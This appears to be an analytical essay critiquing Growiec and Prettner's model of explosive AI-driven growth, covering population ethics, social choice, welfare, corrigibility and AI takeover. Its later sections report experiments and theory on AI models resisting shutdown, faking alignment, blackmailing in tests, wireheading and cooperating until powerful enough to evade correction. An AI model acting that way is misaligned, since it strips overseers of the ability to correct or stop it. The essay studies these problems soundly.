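Growiec and Prettner write that the Millian AI would care only about the total volume of consumption, not about who gets it, because their formula at μ = 1 adds up everyone's consumption and then applies the utility function to the total. An average utilitarian would calculate each person's utility first and then take the average. The order matters because extra consumption is worth less to someone who already has a lot. The table shows two ways to split 100 units between two people with logarithmic utility (θ = 1).

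| Split | Utility of total consumption | Sum of the two utilities | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 99 and 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Distribution would therefore matter a great deal to an AI that maximised average utility. If everyone got the same benefit from the same consumption and redistribution cost nothing, all three AIs would divide consumption equally.

The order also matters for population. Growiec and Prettner expect the Millian AI to want few people and the Benthamite AI to want as many as possible, each with a life barely worth living. Both results require u to apply to consumption per person. If u applied to total consumption, the Millian AI would be indifferent to population size, and the Benthamite AI could raise welfare by adding people without producing anything extra for them.

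Another flaw is that the formula adds inside the brackets where it should average. When two people share 100 units equally, the brackets give 100 at μ = 1, 200 at μ = 0.5 and 25 at μ = −1. A parameter meant to measure dislike of inequality therefore also changes the value of having more people.

These problems do not affect the paper's numerical results, which ignore inequality. The results can apply to either total or average welfare, because steady population growth works like a lower discount rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Benthamite AI that discounts at 4% faces the same calculation as a Millian AI that discounts at 3%.

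### How different would the resulting worlds be?

The three objectives no longer agree once people differ in what they need. Suppose one of the two people has an illness that halves the utility they get from any amount of consumption. An AI that maximised total or average utility would give this person 33 of the 100 units, because the other 67 do more good for the healthy person. The Rawlsian AI in the formula considers only consumption and would give the ill person 50. A Rawlsian AI that considered utility would give them about 90, the amount that makes the two equally well off.

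Control over population makes the differences much larger. The next table uses a corrected formula based on consumption per person, and assumes equal shares and logarithmic utility. A person needs one unit a year to subsist, which gives zero utility, and the economy supplies a million units a year.

| ν | Best consumption per person | Best population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total welfare) | 2.7 | 368,000 |
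| 0.5 | 7.4 | 135,000 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 18,300 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 45 |
| 0 (average welfare) | 1,000,000 | 1 |

If this economy grew a hundredfold, the Benthamite AI would choose a population a hundred times larger, still with 2.7 units per person. The Millian AI would choose a single, extremely rich person. Growiec and Prettner warn that its preference for small populations could lead to anything from birth control to killing. They compare the Rawlsian AI with the Millian AI only at a constant population, but the Rawlsian AI has the same incentive to reduce the population, because fewer people means more for whoever is worst off.

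The limits of human reproduction would delay the Benthamite outcome. Human populations have rarely grown faster than about 4% a year, so if total consumption grew by 25% a year, consumption per person would still rise by about 21%. Digital people would not face this limit. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that digital minds could multiply so fast that average income fell abruptly to near subsistence, and recommend arranging population policy in advance.

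### The repugnant conclusion

The Benthamite AI's choice is a version of a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised in 1984. If only total welfare matters, then for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, a much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) stress in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all, not just utilitarianism.

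Parfit also showed that a series of reasonable steps leads to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten people have a welfare level of 100. Adding ten more at 50, whose lives are well worth living and who harm nobody, does not seem to make things worse. Moving all twenty to 80 then seems better, because it raises total welfare, average welfare and equality. Twenty people at 80 must therefore be better than ten at 100. After twenty rounds of the same two steps, about ten million people live at a level just above 1.

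The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reviews the main ways to avoid that conclusion. Switching to average welfare blocks the first step of the argument, but it implies that millions of people in torment would be better than one person in slightly worse torment. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, but this gives little guidance for choosing between two future populations with no members in common.

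Another option is to count a life as a gain only if it exceeds some critical level. In the example with a million units, the Benthamite AI would choose 27 units of consumption per person instead of 2.7 if the critical level were 10. The difficulty is how to value lives that are worth living but fall below that level. Parfit (2016) distinguished two ways of doing so. If such lives have no value either way, it makes no difference whether they are reasonably good or barely worth living, which Parfit called the callous conclusion. If they count as bad, enough of them would be worse than a smaller number of lives full of suffering, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

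A compromise is to let each extra life add less value as the population grows. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga studied a broad class of such principles and proved that, under a mild condition, any principle in the class that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion instead. They argue that people have poor intuitions about huge numbers and tend to imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists with differing views agreed, without endorsing the conclusion, that a theory can be adequate even if it implies it (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*). They argued in part that the enormous population may never be possible, so theories that differ about it could still lead to the same choice in every real decision. That argument is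 weaker in cornucopia, where an AI with a fast-growing economy and the ability to create digital people might face something close to Parfit's choice.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes the more radical argument that a powerful AI should treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. The argument rests on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six troubling conclusions, including the repugnant and sadistic ones.

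In Parfit's example, the AI cannot leave just one comparison undecided. If it refuses only to compare the ten people at 100 with the twenty at 80, it still ranks the twenty above the mixed population, and the mixed population at least as high as the ten. Together these rankings put the twenty above the ten, which settles the comparison it refused to make. Eckersley proves that in any such cycle of comparisons, at least two must stay undecided.

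An AI of this kind could not maximise the integral in the cornucopia model, which gives every possible future a single number. It would also need a rule for what to do when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking humans, choosing at random or researching the question further, and admits that none of these is ideal.

### Combining many people's preferences

The AI could avoid choosing a moral theory by asking people what they want, but it would then need a way to combine their answers. Suppose three people rank three uses for the economy's surplus:

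| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Longer lives | Higher consumption | Nature restoration |
| Person 2 | Higher consumption | Nature restoration | Longer lives |
| Person 3 | Nature restoration | Longer lives | Higher consumption |

Two of the three prefer longer lives to higher consumption, two prefer higher consumption to nature restoration, and two prefer nature restoration to longer lives, so each option loses a majority vote to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and not simply follow one person.

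Eckersley notes that Arrow's theorem may not apply to an AI, because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. If the AI could measure how much each person would gain, it could add up the gains and avoid the theorem's result. But it would need a common scale for different people's welfare, and the choice of scale determines who counts for more. The example of the ill person shows how much that choice matters. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences if they knew that the AI took into account how strongly they felt.

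Developers of today's AI models already face a small version of this problem when they train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this training compresses many views into a single score, and that the training objective cannot determine the best way to do so. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a common form of this training amounts to a Borda count, in which each option earns a point every time a voter ranks it above another option. A Borda count can reject the majority's first choice. If three voters rank A above B above C and two rank B above C above A, B wins by 7 points to 6.

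*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should decide deliberately whose views to collect and how to combine them. Deciding whose views to collect is especially hard in the cornucopia scenario, because most of the people affected will not have been born yet.

Some methods give people no reason to lie about their preferences. One is a random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a model with a single set of parameters can reproduce the average effect of such a lottery. A lottery gives everyone some influence when it is repeated over thousands of small decisions, such as which patient gets a kidney, but a single draw that fixed the AI's goals for all time would give one person permanent control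 over them.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) points out that human welfare has risen for centuries without any agreed measure of it, which is a fair reply to the claim that Arrow's theorem makes progress impossible. However, that progress came from many people and institutions pursuing different aims, while in the cornucopia scenario one decision-maker pursues one objective. Growiec and Prettner accept that this objective would certainly differ from what some individuals want, so bad outcomes for many people remain plausible even if the AI is aligned in principle.

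The disagreement matters less for goals that a rich economy can meet cheaply. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, which would take 16 to 17 years at 25% growth. At that point an AI could satisfy many competing values almost completely if it gave each some weight. It could not do the same for goals without a limit, such as creating as many happy people as possible.

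### Does more consumption make lives better?

All three objectives measure a person's welfare by consumption. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century and that people would work about 15 hours a week. An eightfold rise would take just over eight years at 25% growth. Incomes have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work 35 to 40 hours. Keynes expected growth to meet absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, but not the desire to feel superior to others, which might never be satisfied.

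Surveys of life satisfaction mostly support the assumption that richer people are better off, though each extra dollar adds less. *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World* (Deaton, 2008) compared answers from more than 100 countries on a scale from 0 to 10, and found that life satisfaction was about 0.6 points higher with each doubling of average income. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used surveys from over 50 countries to estimate θ, which measures how fast extra income loses value. The estimate was 1.26, which supports Growiec and Prettner's preference for values above 1.

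Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that Americans' life satisfaction kept rising with income, but their day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later collected 1.7 million reports of mood from 33,000 working Americans, who recorded their feelings on their phones during the day, and found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together in 2023 and concluded that mood levels off only among the least happy fifth of people, at around $100,000.

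These results provide little evidence about cornucopia. If Deaton's pattern continued, a country with an average score of 7 would reach the maximum of 10 after five doublings, or about 14 years at 25% growth. Either the pattern would break down or the scale would no longer register gains. The studies also compare people at one time, and those with higher incomes differ in other ways. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that countries do not become happier as they grow richer, and economists still dispute how far that is true.

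### Health and long life

The cornucopia formula has no term for how long anyone lives. If consumption is equal, a society in which people die at 80 and others replace them scores the same as one in which people live to 800. Yet longer life may be the most valuable thing the AI could provide. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon free people from biological ageing.

When θ is above 1, the model's utility function implies that long life becomes more important as people get richer. Suppose θ is 1.5 and people already consume 100 times the subsistence level. Unlimited consumption would raise their yearly utility by only 11%, while living 20% longer at their present standard would raise their lifetime utility by 20%, without discounting. Robert Hall and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the United States in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007),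 and projected that the best share of income to spend on health would exceed 30% by 2050.

### Purpose without work

Growiec and Prettner count the loss of agency and purpose as a danger of an automated world, but they place it in one of their failure scenarios. The Cornucopia scenario excludes it by assumption. Trials of unconditional income offer some evidence on whether people cope well when they have less need to work.

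| Trial | Design | Work | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year than the comparison group | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years; 2,000 others received $50 | About 1.3 fewer hours a week | Less stress and better mental health in the first year, which faded by the second |

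The difference in wellbeing in the Finnish trial is uncertain, because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey. Neither trial suggests that money without work makes people miserable. But the payments were temporary and most recipients could not live on them, so work was still necessary, and it was still available.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested whether work improves wellbeing apart from the pay. They assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same pay without work, or neither. Work improved mental wellbeing much more than the money alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. The refugees had very little else to do, so the effect may be smaller for people with more freedom.

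Unemployment may also hurt because other people have jobs. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed long-term unemployed Germans into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose noticeably, although their daily lives hardly changed. The likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to work. If nobody expected anyone to work, much of the shame of unemployment might disappear.

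In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the harder case of a world where technology makes human effort unnecessary in leisure as well as in work. A machine might be the better parent, a pill could replace exercise, and a direct change to the brain could replace studying a language. He answers that people could still have pleasure, rich experience, and activities that they enjoy for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that require their own effort, as players do in a game, and keep traditions that only people can honour. This answer is plausible for people who mainly want to enjoy life, but less so for those who want others to need them.

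### Rank and other species

Growth cannot give everyone more of a good whose value depends on rank, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth, however rich their society becomes. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would have half the purchasing power but a higher rank. Because the choice was hypothetical, it is better evidence that people care about rank than of how much they care.

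If half the benefit of consumption came from having more than others, doubling everyone's consumption would benefit each person half as much as doubling that person's alone. With logarithmic utility, the AI would choose the same growth path, because halving the utility of every path does not change their ranking. But growth would be worth less compared with longer lives or greater safety.

Animals enter the objective only as a source of goods for people. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) describes the whole alignment agenda as very human-centred. Bostrom and colleagues explain why even a small weight on animal welfare could matter. A planner who gives animals no weight will never end factory farming, but one who cares slightly about them may allow it while society is poor and cheap meat is important, and will end it once society is rich enough.

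If digital minds can suffer, an AI that ignores their welfare could mistreat them on a vast scale. But an AI that counts each of them as a person could end up giving them most of the economy's output, because they could soon outnumber humans.

### Can "consumption" mean everything people value?

Economists usually answer these objections by saying that C in the formula can stand for an index of everything that makes life go well, including health, free time and companionship, not just shopping. In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built such an index from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. By their measure, France's welfare was 92% of the American level, although its income per person was 67%.

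This defence works for the model's objective, but C also appears in the rule for capital, where it has to be output that could have become machines instead. An hour with a friend is not part of output, and giving it up does not free up a computer chip. The model's fast growth therefore applies only to C in this narrow sense.

The broad index would grow more slowly. Suppose it gives equal weight to machine-made goods and to things machines cannot multiply, such as rank or other people's attention, with an elasticity of 1 between them. If machine-made goods grew by 25% a year and the rest stayed the same, the index would grow by 12.5%. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal starting quantities, the index could at most double, as in the earlier example of human and machine work. Cures for ageing could instead make welfare grow faster than output for a time. In either case, an economist who reads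 C broadly cannot use output growth to measure how well the AI is doing.

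## What would perfect alignment require?

Besides an agreed measure of welfare, the cornucopia scenario would require an AI that adopts that measure as its goal, keeps it indefinitely and pursues it without disastrous mistakes. Growiec and Prettner group these conditions under alignment and corrigibility, but the two terms cover at least five separate requirements.

| Demand | What happens if it fails |
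|---|---|
| The objective is the right one | The AI pursues a flawed stand-in for human welfare |
| The AI adopts the objective | Training gives the AI some other goal |
| The AI keeps the objective | The goal drifts as the AI rewrites itself or builds a successor |
| The AI corrects the objective | The AI clings to a goal that new knowledge has shown to be mistaken |
| The AI foresees the effects of its actions | The AI harms people by accident |

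If developers had a 90% chance of meeting each of the five demands, and success at one did not affect the others, they would have a 59% chance of meeting them all. To raise that to 95%, they would need a chance of about 99% on each. The real odds could be better, since an AI that predicts well might also detect flaws in its own objective.

### Setting the goal and passing it on

Growiec and Prettner expect trouble with the first demand because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it. For example, an AI that maximised reported life satisfaction could raise the scores by changing how people answer surveys. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to writing contracts. Nobody can list every possible circumstance, so the parties leave gaps for a court to fill later. Greater intelligence alone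 would not fill the gaps, because an AI could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue the goal it has.

An AI might also fail to learn a correct objective, because training covers only some of the situations it will face. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that earns full marks in training. For each such goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, they construct others that favour carrying on, so they conclude that the AI will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption, because someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and current AI models also apply concepts such as theft to new cases. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it shows only that models often generalise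 well, and perfect alignment requires them to do so every time.

The third demand looks easier, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect it. If the goal changed, the AI would stop working towards the old one. But the AI would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, and it may still reinterpret its goal as its understanding of the world changes.

### Why good intentions are not enough

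The cornucopia model sets the yearly risk of extinction, m(t), to zero. The probability that humanity survives until time t is

M(t) = e^(−∫m(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

so M(t) always equals 1. Goals alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose an AI with exactly the right goal makes 1,000 irreversible decisions, such as releasing a new organism or altering the atmosphere, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Humanity then has a 9.5% chance of dying out. The ability to correct mistakes helps with slow damage such as pollution, but not with an error that is fatal the first time.

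Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that even a superhuman AI would have limited foresight. They expect a corrigible AI to notice growing dangers and spend more on safety, but they also note that extinction can happen at any time while the risk is above zero. An AI can therefore be aligned and corrigible in their sense and still fail to produce the cornucopia scenario, because zero risk also requires near-perfect competence, which has no fork in the probability tree.

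### Five departures from the baseline

The paper describes five ways a takeover could go wrong. In the first three, the AI maximises the wrong thing. What people need and what the AI values must both come from the same output, so more of one leaves less for the other.

| Failure | What the AI maximises | How long humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to humans | Utility from some other good | Not at all |
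| A vital good left out | Utility from C₁, although people need both C₁ and C₂ | Until the AI finds a way to stop supplying C₂ |
| A lethal good included | Utility from C and from a good that kills people | Until the AI produces the lethal good |
| Mounting side effects | Utility from C, while growth makes extinction more likely | Until a random date, with eventual extinction certain |
| The AI stops working | Utility from C, until it shuts down | Depends on whether people can rebuild |

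The standard illustration of indifference is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips and takes the energy and materials that people live on.

The AI's objective could omit a good such as fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature. The danger may come late, because the AI might at first be unable to produce the goods in its objective without also producing the omitted one. Whether this failure occurs depends on how the objective counts consumption. If it counts only what living people consume, the AI has to keep them alive, and so has to supply oxygen even if the objective omits it. The greater danger is then to things that make life good but aren't needed for survival, such as freedom or company.

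The lethal good could be a bacterium that turns plant matter into fuel but infects people, or a new drug that produces bliss and addiction. Because the good did not exist when the designers fixed the AI's values, they might have written an objective broad enough to include it.

Side effects include climate change, pollution, a greater risk of nuclear or biological war, and the loss of purpose and social ties. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If the constant of proportionality is 0.001 and consumption starts at subsistence level, humanity can expect to last about 300 years when consumption grows by 1.75% a year, but only 72 years when it grows by 30%.

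The formula for this case does not match its description. The AI is supposed to underestimate the danger, but its objective multiplies utility by the probability of survival, M(t), so an AI that maximised it would take the danger into account. An AI unaware of the danger would maximise the cornucopia scenario's objective, which has no survival term. The two scenarios would then have the same AI and differ only in whether growth is dangerous.

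Safety spending can reduce the danger, but it could be expensive. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the share of output it spends on safety rather than consumption approaches 100% fast enough. Consumption would then grow more slowly than output, whereas in the cornucopia scenario people enjoy fast growth without this cost.

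In the last failure, the AI stops working after people have become dependent on machines they cannot operate or understand. It might have altered itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything, which researchers call wireheading, or it might have switched itself off because it expected negative utility in the future. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly amid violent conflict, and Growiec and Prettner leave open whether they would survive.

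### When an objective leaves something out

The case of the omitted good comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which studies AIs whose objective covers only part of what people care about. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because these are easier to measure.

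The table follows one possible path under these rules, if no quantity can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The AI's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. After true utility peaks at 20, every further gain in the objective makes people worse off. Someone who watched only the objective would see steady progress throughout.

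Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under certain conditions. Everything people care about must compete for limited resources. A large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when each good has diminishing returns. At least one good omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough, and the AI must keep optimising the same objective. In the example, the damage is limited because quantities cannot fall below zero.

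Economic growth does not remove the problem, because an AI that gives a good no value will not supply it however cheap it becomes. But even a small weight can make a large difference. If utility is logarithmic and the objective gives a vital good a weight of 1%, the AI spends 1% of consumption on it. Once consumption has grown a hundredfold, that 1% equals total consumption today. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against leaving a good out of the objective, but a much weaker one against getting its importance slightly wrong.

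One remedy is to forbid the AI from changing anything its objective does not mention, so that gains in the objective are real gains. In the example, though, the system already uses all the available attention, so this rule would prevent any improvement. It would also be hard to apply to a long and unknown list of things, especially in an economy that doubles every three years.

The other remedy is to update the objective regularly. People would tell the AI to work on whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires, watch the results and revise the instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this reliably helps if the AI wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Combining both remedies can lead to the best outcome. Growth of 20% to 30% a year would make it harder for people to react in time, and after a takeover the AI would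 have to make the updates itself.

### Keeping a goal and accepting correction

Updating works only if the AI allows it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why most goals give an AI a reason to refuse. The AI expects to achieve less of its current goal if people change that goal or switch it off, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

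Soares et al. (2015) call an AI corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that people can also correct any new system it builds.

One solution is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose the AI's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The AI can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by doing work worth 9 instead. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

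| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Stop them pressing the button | Provoke them to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An AI resists shutdown if the reward for it is low and seeks shutdown if the reward is high, perhaps by alarming people into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues considered a method that keeps shutdown and continued operation equally valuable to the AI as circumstances change. They found that the AI would then devote no resources to ensuring that machines it builds also shut down when the button is pressed. This flaw would be especially serious in the cornucopia scenario, where growth depends on machines building machines.

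The method also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it evaluates plans as if the button won't be pressed. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, it treats heads as certain and values the plan at 10 instead of 5.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single discounted reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for a safe shutdown across a class of problems in which the AI can tamper with its reward. Cornucopia's objective is a single discounted sum, but the proof concerns correction by humans, which the scenario does not include. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make an AI accept updates, whatever its goal.

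The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests building an AI that has no preference between futures of different lengths, so it has no reason to prolong its own operation. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. In a simple game where players can press a button to get more time for collecting coins, such an AI would choose at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long game offered. In cornucopia the loss could be far greater, because people would depend on an AI that had no preference between working for ten years and working for a thousand.

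Growiec and Prettner's version of corrigibility also requires the AI to accept good changes to its goal and refuse harmful ones, with no human to decide which is which. If it judged changes by its current goal, it would reject almost all of them. They cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Anthropic's Claude resisted a change to its values. To accept the right changes, the AI needs some higher standard. In the February 2026 talk, Growiec mentioned one candidate, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He asked whether anyone could implement it.

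Such a standard would be the AI's real goal, and new facts would never require it to change. In the earlier climate example, an AI that maximised human welfare would change its plans once it learned that growth was wrecking the climate. Only an AI with a narrower goal, such as consumption, would need a new objective. Corrigibility is therefore partly a safeguard against giving the AI the wrong objective, and an AI needs it less when its objective is better.

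### An AI that does not know what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would avoid giving the AI a fixed objective. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) adds that such a machine would generally avoid changing parts of the world whose value it does not know. This would reduce the danger of omitted goods, because the AI would be cautious instead of indifferent where its knowledge had gaps.

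*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why uncertainty could also make an AI accept shutdown. The AI can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. If the person switches it off only when the plan is bad, their decision gives the AI useful information, so proposing the plan is never worse for the AI than the other two options.

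But people make mistakes. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the person decides wrongly some fraction of the time.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which the AI stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example the AI defers to people only while they are less likely to be wrong than it is. This is sometimes the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. But an AI far more capable than any human might consider everyone as unreliable as the toddler, and it would defer less and less as it learned. Keeping it permanently uncertain would not solve this, because *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)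 finds that an AI with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful.

Uncertainty also doesn't remove the first two demands. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to serve a human's interests. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The programmers told the AI to look for the wrong thing, and no amount of learning would correct that.

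Russell acknowledges several open problems. People often act against their own preferences, so an AI that assumed they were rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and an AI could make its job easier by gradually shaping people to want whatever is easy to provide. In the cornucopia scenario, the AI would have many opportunities to do this because it would control most of what people experience.

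### Where alignment stood in late 2026

Developers do not give their models a utility function for society. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes in prose how its models should behave. The cornucopia objective would require a single total, which written principles like these do not provide. The principles also keep the models subject to human oversight, so they describe an assistant rather than a planner that nobody can overrule.

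Models do not always behave as their developers intend, and whether they allow themselves to be shut down can depend heavily on their instructions. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Even at 2%, a model would have an 87% chance of avoiding shutdown at least once in 100 runs, if runs were independent. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.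 Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction mattered more. Schlatter's experiment also covered only one kind of task, in which avoiding shutdown did no harm.

Training can also help. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19% by improving its training data. Falling rates can be misleading, though, because developers may train later models on text that describes the tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on many tasks.

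These results support the view that alignment is improving steadily. Clearer instructions and better training data have greatly reduced bad behaviour. If progress continued, each generation of AI could help supervise the next. Growiec and Prettner describe this as the industry's main strategy, but they doubt that it will work and claim a consensus that training on human feedback will fail for TAI. That overstates the agreement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that most AIs will probably treat their goals as settled, but it also gives weight to Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference in training could make deference a stable trait.

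The cornucopia assumption, however, requires a far lower failure rate. Since o3 still avoided shutdown in 2% of runs, developers would have to reduce the rate 20,000-fold to reach one in a million. Even a measured rate of zero would not show that they had succeeded, because a test with a few hundred runs is very unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million. The tests also measure behaviour only while people are in charge. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goal might cooperate until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, in which case good test results would reveal little about what it would do after a takeover.

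Thorstad questions whether imperfect alignment must lead to disaster. A dog does not always do what its owner wants, but it will not eat the owner. Similarly, an AI that cared even moderately about people would treat an urgent request to stop as a sign of danger. This is a reasonable objection to Growiec and Prettner's tree, in which every takeover by an imperfectly aligned AI leads to doom. The argument is less reassuring when an AI controls the supply of food and energy, because small errors in its goal could affect everyone.

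## Does the scenario require humans to give up control?

An imperfectly aligned AI would be less dangerous if people could still overrule it. Growiec and Prettner argue that an economy cannot combine this safeguard with explosive growth, which requires an AI takeover. All production depends on management, politics, defence and other high-level decisions. If people keep making these decisions, human thinking remains essential, so automation is only partial and people limit how fast the economy can grow.

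Growiec and Prettner claim that competition would drive a takeover, because firms and governments that hand decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that don't. They also claim that one AI might eventually dominate the rest, and that the change would be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. They expect advanced AI to seek control in any case, since resources and power help with almost any goal.

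### Do human decisions have to slow the economy?

People can hand over decisions without losing control of them, but the argument conflates the two. By Growiec and Prettner's own definition, a takeover happens only when people can no longer interfere. Shareholders leave almost every decision to managers, yet they can still replace the board. Similarly, AI could make every routine decision while people kept the power to change its instructions. Production would never have to wait for a person, so it could be fully automated without a takeover.

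Growiec and Prettner hold that fully automated research is enough for a growth explosion. If so, AI could run the laboratories while people ran governments, armies and most firms. To show that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, Growiec and Prettner would also have to show that people could not confine AI to research.

People would still have to make some decisions, such as what the economy should aim for. Suppose these decisions take 5% of people's working time today, and machines free the other 95%. The table shows when such decisions would fill all working time if output grew by 25% a year.

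| How the number of human decisions grows | Output when people run out of time | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to output | 20 times today's | 12 |
| With the square root of output | 400 times today's | 24 |
| With the cube root of output | 8,000 times today's | 36 |
| Not at all | No limit | Never |

Choosing goals is close to the last row, because a parliament does not need a hundred times as long to pass a budget a hundred times as large. Approving individual factories or drugs is closer to the first row.

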